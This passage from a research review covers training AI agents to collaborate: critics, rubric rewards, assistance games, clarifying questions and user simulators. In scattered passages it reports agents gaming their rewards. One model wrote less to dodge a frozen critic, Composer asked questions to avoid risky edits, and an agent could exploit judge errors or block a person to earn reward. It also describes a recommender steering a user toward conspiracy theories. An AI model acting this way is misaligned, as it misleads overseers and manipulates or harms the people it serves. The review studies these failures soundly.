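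In one experiment, a model wrote eight-sentence biographies, the critic picked out a doubtful fact, and an automatic checker compared it with Wikipedia. After training, 88.9% of the facts were correct, compared with 86.7% for a method that checked every fact during training. Using the critic reduced the number of checks from about 439,000 to 77,000. The gains were small in programming, where the critic proposed tests that the code might fail. The average score over several benchmarks rose from 50.8 to 53.2 for one starting model and from 55.1 to 56.6 for another. Training on ordinary tests raised the scores to 52.3 and 55.9 but used about eleven times as many problems.

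Wu and colleagues also tried freezing the critic. In the biography task with a smaller model, this gave a slightly higher share of correct facts (82.5% against 81.7%), but the model did so by writing less. Its biographies contained about 18 correct facts each, compared with nearly 22 when the critic kept learning. In programming, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% as the model learned to avoid them.

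The method depends on the outside check. When the researchers replaced the check's verdicts with random ones, the model ended up slightly worse than before training. A critic could help by flagging a doubtful figure in the market report, which a program could then compare with the source data. But if the critic objected that the report ignores timing, only the manager could say whether that was a flaw. Using another AI judge instead would bring back the errors that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

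### Adding one criterion at a time

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) keep a fixed list of criteria but introduce them gradually. They first trained models on a single criterion each, such as plot coherence. Performance on that criterion kept improving for 200 steps, but overall story quality peaked after about 100 and then declined. They therefore add a new criterion every 100 steps. The newest gets half the weight, and the earlier ones share the rest.

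The judge, a frozen copy of the model before training, compares the stories in pairs instead of scoring each one separately. A story's reward on a criterion is the share of the other stories it beats. With eight stories, one that beats five of the other seven on the newest criterion gets 5/7. If it beats an average of three of the seven on the older criteria, its reward is the average of the two, (5/7 + 3/7) / 2, or about 0.57. Every comparison has a winner and a loser, so the average reward is always one half, and the rewards can't all rise toward the maximum as they did with the fixed rubric in AppWorld.

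A model can act as its own teacher because judging a story is easier than writing one. When the untrained model wrote several stories and picked one as the best, an outside judge usually preferred that story to one written in a single attempt.

Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of responses, and preferred the trained model to the original 70.5% of the time. They did not compare it with a model trained on a fixed rubric, so for that we have only the verdicts of AI judges. On one creative writing benchmark, judges from three companies all gave the new method a higher win rate against the original model than the fixed rubric. On a second benchmark, for fiction, GPT-5.2's verdicts help to show which parts of the method mattered:

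| Training | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, marks | 57.5% |
| Fixed rubric with criteria dropped at random, marks | 65.7% |
| Fixed rubric, comparisons | 69.6% |
| Gradual rubric, marks | 55.7% |
| Gradual rubric, comparisons | 73.9% |

For fiction, most of the benefit came from comparing stories, and introducing criteria gradually helped only in combination with that. On HealthBench, introducing criteria gradually accounted for most of the gain over a fixed rubric. The fixed rubric improved the score by 8.3%, the gradual rubric with each answer marked separately by 13.4%, and the full method by 14.6%. Motwani and colleagues suggest that health criteria, such as whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects, are easy to mark one answer at a time, while a judge needs a second story for comparison to tell whether a plot is clear. The order of the criteria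 doesn't seem to matter much, since three other orders did about as well or better on the fiction benchmark.

The main idea of *Rubric Dropout* (2026) is to drop criteria at random, which also helped here. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing faulty criteria before training starts, and developers could combine this with any of these methods. All of them make a given list of criteria harder to exploit. Only the methods that write new criteria can add what the list lacks, and they leave a model to decide what to add.

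### Keeping the judge within limits

Developers can also limit the damage a judge does by letting an automatic check overrule it. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, call their version HERO. A program first accepts or rejects each answer, and a reward model then ranks the answers within each of those two groups. Let s be an answer's score from the reward model, rescaled so that the worst in its group gets 0 and the best gets 1. The reward is

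r = 1 − β + 2βs if the program accepts the answer

r = −α + 2αs if the program rejects it

When α and β are both 0.1, accepted answers receive a reward between 0.9 and 1.1, and rejected answers receive one between −0.1 and 0.1. A rejected answer therefore can't outscore an accepted one, however highly the reward model rates it. The method also gives more weight to prompts where the reward model's scores vary most.

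Damani and colleagues' method multiplies the result of the program's check by a discriminator's estimate, so every answer the program rejects scores zero. HERO still ranks the rejected answers, so the agent can learn even when all its attempts are rejected. This is useful when the program often rejects correct answers. In a test on mathematics problems with awkward answer formats, one standard checker accepted 38.6% of the correct answers and 1.6% of the wrong ones. At its most lenient setting, a reward model accepted 91.7% of the correct answers but also 46.4% of the wrong ones.

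On problems of this kind, a small model trained with HERO scored 66.3, compared with 57.1 for training with the checker alone and 54.6 with the reward model alone. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) also cites work in which combining verifiable and rubric rewards worked better than using either alone. But the problems in the HERO experiment have right answers, even if a program can't reliably recognise them. For the market report, a developer could use a program to check that the totals match the spreadsheet and let a judge rank the reports that pass. The judge would still decide almost everything the manager cares about, and an excellent report with one wrong total would rank below a dull one without mistakes.

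### Can a judge tell what the person thought?

All these methods need a judge whose verdicts resemble those of the people the work is for. The best judges come close when the criteria are explicit. Mahmoud and colleagues report that their three frontier models agreed with medical and scientific experts about as well as such experts agree with each other. Judging what a particular person thought of a piece of work is harder when nobody has written down what she wanted.

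Hayati, Setiani and colleagues (2026), in *KOLAB*, tested this with recordings of real work. Fifty professionals from 40 occupations, including architects and lawyers, worked on problems from their own jobs with Claude and sometimes other AI tools. In 115 hours of recordings, annotators found 692 cases in which a person responded to the AI's output. People adopted the output as it was in 65.9% of them, modified it in 19.1% and rejected it in 15.0%. Many of these responses took place in other software, where the agent could not see them. One architect, for example, rebuilt Claude's floor plan in a design program, keeping the zoning but correcting the circulation.

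The researchers showed models a video that stopped when the AI delivered its output, and asked them to forecast the response. They scored the forecasts by F1, which combines two quantities for each type of response. Precision P is the share of the model's forecasts of that type that were right, and recall R is the share of the real cases that it caught:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The final score is the average over the three types, so a model can't do well just by forecasting the most common one. Always forecasting "adopt" would be right 65.9% of the time, but it would score 79.4% for adoption and zero for the other two types, an average of 26.5%. GPT-6 Astra scored 51.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 49.2%, but these scores are only roughly comparable because the researchers tested GPT-6 on only 349 of the cases to save money. Both models were much worse at foreseeing rejection than adoption, although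 an agent most needs to foresee rejections. Even when the video included the person's response, GPT-6 reached only 71%.

The professionals also rated their satisfaction with the collaboration from 1 to 5, and the models predicted these ratings from video of the work. Accuracy was measured by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the model ranks the sessions' steps in the same order as the professionals did and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. GPT-6 had the highest correlation, 0.38, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 0.08. For the quality of the output, GPT-6's correlation was 0.35.

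Users gave mostly high ratings in the survey after each session, with 54.9% of satisfaction ratings at 5 and 29.7% at 4. A model that always guessed 5 would have been off by 0.68 points on average, slightly less than any of the models tested. Average error is therefore a poor measure of whether a judge can tell good work from bad. The correlations are also uncertain because the data include so few unhappy users, and GPT-6's correlation varied considerably between runs.

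Hayati and colleagues hope that a model able to recover such ratings could provide the reward for training collaborative agents. Current models would provide a poor one. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave an average of 4.83 to work that people had rated 1 and 4.95 to work they had rated 5. If an agent made several attempts and this judge gave nearly all of them a 5, the advantages would be close to zero, and any remaining differences would have little to do with whether the person was satisfied.

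The judges had to work out from the recordings what each person wanted. The dataset also includes rubrics the professionals wrote for their own steps, so researchers could test how much better a judge does with them.

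## How should an agent act, and when should it ask, while it does not know the goal?

An agent that is unsure what a person wants can ask her, watch how she reacts, or start on the parts of the job that will be needed whichever result she wants. It has these options because it is still working, whereas a judge that misunderstands what she wanted can only give the finished work an inaccurate score. The agent has little reason to learn to use these options if it is rewarded as though the instructions were complete. It needs a reward that depends on what the person actually wants, and a way to find that out as it works.

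### A game in which only the person knows the goal

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave this situation a mathematical form that researchers now usually call an assistance game. A person and an agent act in the same world, and at each step both receive the same reward:

r = R(s, h, a; θ)

Here s is the state of the world, h is the person's action, a is the agent's action, and θ is what the person wants, which she knows. The agent starts with only a probability for each possible value of θ and revises these probabilities as it sees what she does. Because they share the reward, the agent gains by learning about θ whenever that would improve its actions, and the person gains by teaching it, so neither learning nor teaching needs a separate reward.

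In one of the paper's examples, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the agent then makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52, and the agent at first considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If she were working alone, she would make two paperclips, since they are worth slightly more. But an agent that sees this learns only that θ is above 0.5. The average of the remaining possible values is 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her own two items are worth 0.04 less, but the agent concludes that she is almost indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The best way to do a task is therefore not always the best way to show someone what you want, and an agent that assumes people are always doing the task as well as they can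 may misread them.

Most of the methods in the earlier sections learn a reward first and then optimise it. During optimisation, the agent's estimate of the goal is fixed, so it has nothing to gain by asking. Shah, Freire and colleagues argued in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020) that assistance games are a better approach. According to *A sketch of helpfulness theory with equivocal principals*, an agent in such a game has an incentive to ask questions only as they become relevant, and to make plans that keep options open. An agent writing the market report could start by collecting the figures that any version would need. It could wait until it has to choose a structure before asking the manager what her decision depends on, and by then she may have a better answer. An agent that had to learn all her preferences first would need to ask about many things that never come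 up.

### When a question is worth asking

Suppose the agent has a best guess about which report the manager wants, and the guess is right with probability p. The right report is worth 10 to her, the wrong one is worth 2, and answering a question costs her 1. If the agent goes ahead without asking, the expected value is

10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 8p

If the agent asks and she gives the right answer, the value is 10 − 1 = 9. Guessing is worth 2 + 8p, where p is the probability that the agent's guess is right, so the agent should ask when p is below 0.875. An agent that is 80% sure should ask, because guessing is worth only 8.4, while one that is 90% sure should proceed without asking, because guessing is worth 9.2.

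Whether to ask also depends on how easily a wrong report can be fixed and how well the manager can answer. If the wrong report were easy to fix and therefore worth 9, guessing would be worth 9 + p, and asking would never be better. If her answer has a 90% chance of being right, asking is worth only 8.2, and the confidence threshold for guessing falls from 0.875 to 0.775. If asked on the first morning, she would probably have requested the market's size, so an early draft would have helped her more than a question.

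A question is also useless if no answer to it would change what the agent does. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a robot that collects food for someone whose tastes it does not know. The foods are a cherry, a pear, an apple and corn. The robot can make only four moves, which leaves two routes that might be best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. Methods that try to learn the person's tastes equally well for every food would ask about all four.

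### Helping to build a house without seeing the plan

Before 2025, researchers had solved assistance games only with very few possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) presents a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals and compares it with earlier examples that had fewer than 20. In the new game, a person and an assistant build a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations with ten types of block. Only the person can see the plan. Placing or breaking a block earns 1 point if it brings the building closer to the plan and loses 1 point if it takes the building further from it.

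An assistant that is right about a block with probability p can expect 2p − 1 points for placing it, so it should place the block only when it is more than 50% sure. It needs to know little about the plan to dig the foundation, but a lot to add the final decorations.

Laidlaw and colleagues first trained the assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and it learned to build almost nothing. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so the easiest thing to learn from the reward was to stop placing them. The reward was also noisy because it depended on the person's actions as well as the assistant's. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but the researchers warn that this could be dangerous, since the assistant might earn more reward by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

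The paper's algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network uses everything that has happened so far to predict which type of block belongs at each location and what the person will do next. A search procedure then simulates sequences of actions and scores them by their average reward over the goals that the network predicts are possible. Training uses the real plan to correct the network's predictions. AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a system that learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level, where the rules and the score are known from the start.

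The main tests used a simulated person who imitated recordings of real players:

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Laidlaw and colleagues also trained an assistant by imitation, much as developers train language models on example responses. A more realistic simulated person needed 245 building actions when working alone, 241 with the imitating assistant and 179 with AssistanceZero. The imitating assistant learned from only a few recordings of an expert human assistant, so more data might have narrowed the gap. The researchers did not compare these methods with full training on human feedback, which they thought would be hard to apply because nobody can easily judge whether a single step to the left was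 helpful.

Sixteen people then each built a house four times, in random order: alone, with each of the two AI assistants, and with an expert human. They rated the imitating assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When a person broke one or two wrong blocks, it would break the rest itself.

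The participants had the plan on their screens, so they knew exactly what they wanted. The assistant could move, place and break blocks or do nothing, but it could not ask questions. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can learn to act sensibly while unsure of a goal that someone else knows, but helping someone like the manager would require more.

Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how the method might work for language models. The actions would be chat messages, and the hidden goal would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the user, and another would judge the result against the description. CollabLLM does part of this by training a model through conversations with a simulated user. An assistant that fooled the simulated user would still get a low reward from the judge, but it could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead.

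### Training an agent to seek help

Ordinary training on human feedback may discourage agents from asking questions. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that this training usually compares single responses, and a question can easily look less helpful than a confident answer, even if asking would have led to a better result three messages later.

In *Adaptive Collaboration with Humans*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026) train agents directly to decide when to seek help. Several copies of a language model work on a problem together. In each round, every copy can endorse an existing solution, write a new one or hand the problem to an expert. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with a small deduction for writing a new solution and a larger one for using the expert. If the expert were right 90% of the time and using the expert reduced the reward by 0.1, an agent should hand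 over any problem on which its own chance of success was below 80%. The agents also learn by imitating the expert's solutions.

The "human expert" in these experiments was GPT-4o-mini, which is stronger than the 8-billion-parameter Llama model the agents used. The next table shows how accuracy and use of the expert changed during training on GSM8K (school mathematics), AMC (competition mathematics) and MMLU (general knowledge). Each cell gives the accuracy, then the share of decisions that called on the expert.

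| Training | GSM8K | AMC | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2%, 29% | 33.3%, 24% | 68.3%, 19% |
| Rewards only | 88.4%, 26% | 32.5%, 20% | 70.5%, 15% |
| Rewards and imitation of the expert | 89.9%, 17% | 35.8%, 12% | 73.6%, 5% |

Learning when to ask made the agents rely somewhat less on the expert, with little or no loss of accuracy. Most of the drop in requests came when they also learned from the expert's answers and so needed less help. Yang and colleagues report that their system outperformed every multi-agent method they compared it with, but those methods had no expert to ask. On GSM8K, the best of those methods scored 84.9%, and the new system had about two-thirds of its lead over that score before any training.

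GPT-4o-mini can answer any number of questions without tiring, and the researchers set the penalty for each one. With real users, a developer would have to decide how much of a person's time a better answer is worth. If the penalty is too low, an agent can use questions to avoid difficult work, as Cursor's Composer did when it learned to put off risky edits by asking for clarification. The agents in this experiment also asked for solutions to problems with known answers, so they did not have to learn what anyone wanted.

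### Do current agents ask too little or too much?

Research on incomplete software requests comes closer to this problem. *Asking What Matters* (2026) studies agents that can question a simulated user once before they start to write code. It describes current agents as brittle when instructions leave things out. To measure which kinds of missing information matter most across 700 tasks, it uses Shapley values, which average the benefit of a piece of information over all the orders in which the agent could receive it.

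Suppose an agent fixes 20% of bugs from a vague report, 30% if it also has the error message, 40% if it instead knows the intended behaviour, and 60% if it has both. Knowing the intended behaviour adds 20 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is 25. The error message adds 10 or 20, so its Shapley value is 15. An agent with time for only one question should ask about the intended behaviour. The user also has to be able to answer. Someone who reports a bug can usually say what she expected to happen, but may not know which part of the program is at fault.

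*Asking What Matters* also warns against excess questions. They take up the user's time without improving the result, because anything the agent learns from them comes with irrelevant information that hinders it, so an agent can ask too many questions and still miss the important one. Shao and colleagues saw a similar problem when agents asked real users about things the users had already explained.

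Two other benchmarks test how well agents ask clarifying questions, but not how often they ask without being encouraged to. *ClarEval* (2026) makes short programming tasks ambiguous by omitting the goal, removing a constraint or replacing a precise term with a vague one. The agent is instructed to ask when something is unclear, so one that does well might still guess in ordinary use.

*SWE-Clar* (2026) uses larger jobs, in which the agent plays a freelancer delivering software to a client with incomplete requirements. Another language model plays the client. Before writing anything, the agent inspects the client's files and decides what to ask and when to stop asking. Its instructions are to ask about what it has found, preferably one decision at a time, and not to open with a generic questionnaire about the whole project. They also describe the existing code's behavior as evidence, but not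 proof, of what the client wants.

The 2026 evidence is therefore clearer that agents choose their questions poorly than that they ask too many or too few. Counting questions would not show whether an agent asks too often, because the right number depends on how serious a mistake would be and how much the person minds answering. Tests with simulated users cannot measure how much real users mind.

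### The cost of working out what to do

Assistance games are hard to solve exactly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a single imaginary coordinator could choose the strategies for both players, which makes the problem much easier than most games with hidden information. But the coordinator must choose the person's action for each goal she might have, so with three possible actions and ten possible goals, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 plans to consider at each step.

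Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the fact that the person already knows her goal. This lets them find her best action for each goal separately. With three actions and ten possible goals, they compare three actions ten times instead of comparing 59,049 plans. Their method also drops the assumption that she acts perfectly rationally. More recently, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, gave the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a version of the game in which the two players meet repeatedly. They measure "assistance regret", the gap between what the pair achieved and what the best joint strategy in hindsight would have achieved.

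Neither result makes it practical to search through 10⁴⁰⁰ plans for a house, so AssistanceZero relies on approximate predictions. Lawrence Chan, who worked on assistance games as a student, concludes in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later* that they were too hard to apply to large models. He notes that by 2022 developers had settled on the cruder method of training a reward model and optimising against it. AssistanceZero weakens this objection, but only for one building game. A language model trained in an assistance game still might not learn to keep track of its own uncertainty. It might only learn habits that earned rewards during training, and these could fail on an unfamiliar kind of task.

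### When the agent misreads the person

An agent can learn about someone's goal from her actions only if it has a reasonable idea of how goals lead to actions. Laidlaw and colleagues compared several simulated people with real ones on building a house. After five minutes, the real people had finished 42% of the house on average, compared with 96% for a simulated person trained purely to earn points and 17% for one trained purely to imitate people. A simulated person that combined imitation and planning came closest, with 44%. Assistants trained with the unrealistically efficient simulated people worked worst with other simulated people, and those trained with the combined kind worked best.

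People may also still be learning what they like. Chan's *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) models a person who chooses repeatedly between options and learns what each is worth only by trying it. At each step the person suggests an option, the agent picks one, and the person sees the result. Suppose the manager has only ever used one data supplier and keeps suggesting it. An agent that assumes she knows her preferences will always choose that supplier, so she will never find out that another is better. An agent that accounts for her learning might try the other one. In simulations, agents with the right model of how people learn usually helped them, but agents that ignored the learning could leave them worse off than having no agent.

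*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) avoids guessing the goal, on the grounds that a slightly wrong guess can lead an agent to do real harm. Its agent tries to empower people, which means giving them more influence over what happens next. This could suit an assistant that gathers and organises the manager's data. But the manager also wants an argument, and the agent has to choose what to leave out when it writes one.

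### Goals that change during the work

In an assistance game, the goal parameter θ is fixed. *Learning known information when the information is not* objects that people often have no complete goal for an agent to discover. They have partial preferences that suit familiar situations, and they have to build the rest. Even Chan's bandit problem leaves out part of this process because the value of each option never changes, as he explains in *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*.

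In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) let θ change at every step and let the agent's actions influence how it changes. In one of their examples, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to Bob. He dislikes the first one, so showing it earns −100, but it makes him want more, and each later one earns +100. The total after three steps is +100, so an agent rewarded at each step for pleasing Bob will turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

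Learning Bob's preferences at the start and keeping them fixed does not solve the problem. If he already believes in conspiracies when the system learns what he likes, it will keep feeding them to him and pull him back if he starts to doubt. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They compare eight ways of deciding whose judgement should count, and find a weakness in each:

| What the agent tries to satisfy | Weakness |
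|---|---|
| The person's view at each moment | It may pay to make her easier to please |
| Her final view | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Her initial view | She may be unable to change her mind |
| The views she would have had without the agent | The agent cannot help her improve on them |
| Her view at each moment, without influencing it | The agent may be able to do very little |
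| Her view of the next step only | The agent is less capable, and may still offer clickbait |
| One view chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every view she might come to hold | Doing nothing may be the only acceptable action |

Under the rule in the last row, every possible version of the person must consider the agent's behaviour at least as good as doing nothing. This rule protects Bob, but the agent could not use it to decide which report to write. Suppose the manager would at first have given the thirty pages on market size 8 out of 10 and the case for waiting 4, but after the second draft would have given them 3 and 9. Both versions of her prefer either report to no report, so the rule permits either one.

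Most people would trust the manager's later view because she changed her mind by learning something. But Bob is just as sure of his later view, and the scores alone do not distinguish the two cases. Carroll and colleagues similarly point out that changing the story behind an example, while keeping its mathematics the same, can make objectionable influence look desirable.

One reply is that the manager's real goal was always to make a good decision, and only her beliefs about which report would help were changing. An assistance game could then still describe her, provided the agent knew she was learning. But this reply doesn't cover everyone. Carroll and colleagues also describe Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some. She may have learned nothing new about fast food, and the assistant still has to decide which request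 to follow.

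## How can an agent practise working with people when no person is present?

An agent needs thousands of conversations to learn when to ask questions and how to use the answers, far more than the manager has time for. Developers can replace her with a user simulator, a language model that plays the person the agent works with. Researchers also use simulated users to test finished agents, as in Collaborative Gym. The quality of the simulator matters even more in training, because the agent learns whatever behaviour earns a reward with the simulator, whether or not it would help a person.

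### Why scoring single replies discourages questions

When people or models judge each reply by itself, they tend to score a confident answer higher than a question, as Laidlaw and colleagues pointed out. *COLLABLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) traces the passivity of many language models to this kind of scoring. Every reply can score well while the conversation ends badly, because none of the scores covers a reply's effect on later turns. Planning suffers too, because scoring an introduction and a conclusion separately doesn't reward a model for making them fit together.

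In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks for a Python function that splits a text file into words. One reply was finished code that also removed punctuation and common words, which the user had not asked for. The other reply asked which splitting method the user wanted and how to handle errors. A judge of helpfulness preferred the code. Both replies scored zero for task success, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. With marks added for brevity and engagement, the question scored slightly higher than the code, but it scored clearly higher only when the researchers simulated the next two or three turns.

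### How CollabLLM looks ahead

CollabLLM, the training method that Wu and colleagues propose, scores a reply by what happens after it. The simulator, GPT-4o-mini, has a goal that the agent can't see. For each candidate reply, the simulator and the agent continue the conversation for a few turns, and they do this several times because the conversation could go in different directions. Each continued conversation gets the score

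R = S − min(λN, 1) + J

Here S is task success, N is the length of the conversation in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and J is an AI judge's score from 0 to 1 for qualities such as engagement. The researchers set λ to 0.0001 for documents, so 1,000 tokens lower R by 0.1, and to 0.0005 for code and mathematics. The reply's "multiturn-aware reward" is the average of R over the simulated futures.

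Suppose the manager asks for a market report, and the agent can either write a full draft or ask what decision the report is for. Training simulates three futures for each reply:

| Reply | Future | Task success | Length penalty | Judge's mark | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full draft | 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Full draft | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Full draft | 3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
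| Question | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Question | 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Question | 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

The draft averages 0.4 and the question averages 1.0, so training makes the agent more likely to ask the question. In the second future that follows the question, the simulated user gave a vague answer and the report turned out badly, but the other two futures went well enough to make up for it.

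Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, in several ways. In supervised fine-tuning, it imitated the replies with the highest rewards. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learned to prefer high-reward replies to low-reward ones. These replies came either from conversations generated beforehand (offline) or from the model itself during training (online). They also used PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that had failed in the house-building game.

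The models were tested on 100 articles, 600 programming problems and 200 hard mathematics problems, again with simulated users. BLEU measures how much of a document's wording matches the original article.

| Model | Documents (BLEU) | Code (pass rate) | Mathematics (accuracy) | Thousands of tokens (documents, code, mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% | 2.49, 1.59, 3.40 |
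| Original, prompted to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% | 2.18, 1.51, 2.90 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 35.2 | 11.7% | 13.5% | 2.21, 1.35, 2.88 |
| PPO | 38.5 | 14.0% | 13.0% | 2.00, 1.35, 2.59 |
| Offline DPO | 36.4 | 12.3% | 15.5% | 2.15, 1.35, 2.40 |
| Online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% | 2.00, 1.31, 2.37 |

The paper reports an average relative improvement of 18.5% in task performance over the best baseline. For online DPO, the absolute gains over the prompted model were 1.8 points on documents, 2 on code and 4 on mathematics, which is eight more problems out of 200. An AI judge's mark for interactivity on the document task rose much more, from 62 to 92 out of 100. But the judge was told to give the top mark only to assistants that ask all the relevant questions, and the training reward also included a mark for engagement.

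A comparison of rewards on the document task helps to separate these effects. Rewards based on one, two or three future turns all beat rewards for the immediate reply alone, even when the immediate reward included all three terms of the formula. Including more future turns generally helped but took more computation, so the researchers used two turns and three sampled futures in training.

The trained model also asked for clarification more often on an unfamiliar task, which was to answer questions about a text. It did so for 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16.3% for the original model. However, it answered only 72.3% of the clear questions directly, down from 90.4%, so it had also learned to ask for clarification when there was no need.

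### Trying the trained model with people

Wu and colleagues then had 201 online workers write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants: the original model, the prompted one or CollabLLM. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6%. People spent 10.4% less time with it than with the original model and 15.6% less than with the prompted one, which tended to repeat its questions. One participant liked that CollabLLM made them think of new things, but another complained of having to repeat information.

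These results matter more than the simulated ones because success in the simulations was fixed in advance. The simulator's instructions tell it to be vague at first, save effort and make occasional mistakes, but for documents they also include the finished article, described as what the user considers satisfactory. The programming problems came with tests, and the mathematics problems came with known answers. The agent therefore practised drawing out a goal that already existed. To simulate the manager this way, a developer would have to give the simulator the four-page case for waiting a year, which would then be the simulated manager's goal from the first message.

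The human participants started with only a rough idea of what they wanted to write. Their ratings are good evidence that habits an agent learns from fixed goals can also help people with less definite goals. But the study did not measure whether anyone's goal changed during the work.

### A critic that knows the answer

Simulating several ways a conversation could continue after every reply takes a lot of computation. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a critic to score each turn using information hidden from the agent. Its benchmark, ColBench, has two kinds of task. In one, the agent writes a Python function of up to 50 lines from an incomplete description, and a simulated user answers its questions by consulting the reference code. In the other, the agent designs a web page, and the simulated user compares it with a reference page and describes the differences.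 Each conversation lasts at most ten rounds.

For code, the reward is 1 if the function passes all ten hidden tests and 0 otherwise. Because the reward comes only at the end, it can't be used to tell which of the agent's questions helped. Suppose the agent asks what the function should return for an empty list. A critic can't tell from the conversation alone whether this question matters, but if it is given the reference code, it can check whether empty lists get special treatment.

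The critic is a language model that receives the conversation and the reference solution. Its score for a turn with L tokens is

A = (1/L) × Σ log(p / p₀)

where p is the probability that the critic assigns to each token of the agent's reply, and p₀ is the probability from a copy of the same model before training. If the critic makes every token 10% more probable, the turn scores log 1.1, or about 0.1. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues train the critic on pairs of conversations about the same task, using the Bradley–Terry formula to make the turn scores add up to more for the more successful conversation. They then sample 16 replies at each turn, rank them with the critic, and train the agent to prefer replies from the top half to replies from the bottom half. This stage needs no further conversations, simulated or real.

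| Agent | Functions passing all tests | Web pages closer to the reference than GPT-4o's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 22.4% | 33.8% |
| Trained to imitate successful conversations | 28.2% | 38.6% |
| Trained to prefer better conversations | 34.4% | 42.8% |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 40.4% | 50.0% |

Conversation itself made a large difference. When GPT-4o had to write the function without asking anything, it succeeded only 16.2% of the time.

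When the critic had no access to the reference code, success fell from 40.4% to 31.2%, lower than with training on whole conversations without a critic. The method therefore depends on somebody having the answer before training starts. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a real collaborator may have only a general idea of the product, but they consider it reasonable to assume a clear reference because it makes evaluation more reliable. A critic for the market report would have no such reference.

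### Practice on many kinds of conversation

*UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead varies the kind of conversation, using eight environments in which a language model plays the user and fixed rules mostly decide success. In one, the agent has to guess what the user is thinking of. In others, it plans a trip around preferences the user hasn't stated, or tries to change the user's mind. The agent trained in five environments, and the other three tested whether its skills carried over.

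A useful question often earns no reward by itself because it only narrows down the possibilities. When each turn received only its own reward, training collapsed. The best method gave all turns in a conversation equal credit, based on a score that favours early progress:

score = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at turn t and γ is at most 1. If γ is 0.8, a point earned on the second turn is worth 0.8, and one earned on the sixth is worth about 0.33. An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 0.565 across the environments when trained on this score and 0.508 when trained on a plain sum of the rewards. GPT-4o, without this training, averaged 0.445.

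The agents improved much more in the environments they had practised in than in unseen ones. The travel score of a smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, rose from 0.14 to 0.51. In the unseen environments, it won five more of 41 guessing games and answered one more of 125 search questions. These gains include the effect of first training the model to imitate GPT-4o's conversations, a step Qian and colleagues found was necessary for reinforcement learning to keep improving it.

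The agents did better when people replaced the simulator in two of the games. The smaller model's score in the guessing game rose from 0.61 to 0.78. The simulated user had mostly answered "yes", "no" or "maybe", while people treated the game as a joint effort and offered hints. However, tests on customer service show that people are not always easier to work with.

Other training methods deliberately make the simulated user less helpful. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes one that rewrites precise requests as vague ones, so that the agent learns to ask questions only when it needs to.

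### How simulated users differ from people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of airline and retail customer service. They then gave the same tasks to 31 simulators. Of the people's messages, 29.0% were short and 15.3% were polite, compared with 1.0% and 49.0% of GPT-4o's. Simulators tended to give all their details at once and to change approach politely when the agent made a mistake, where a person might complain.

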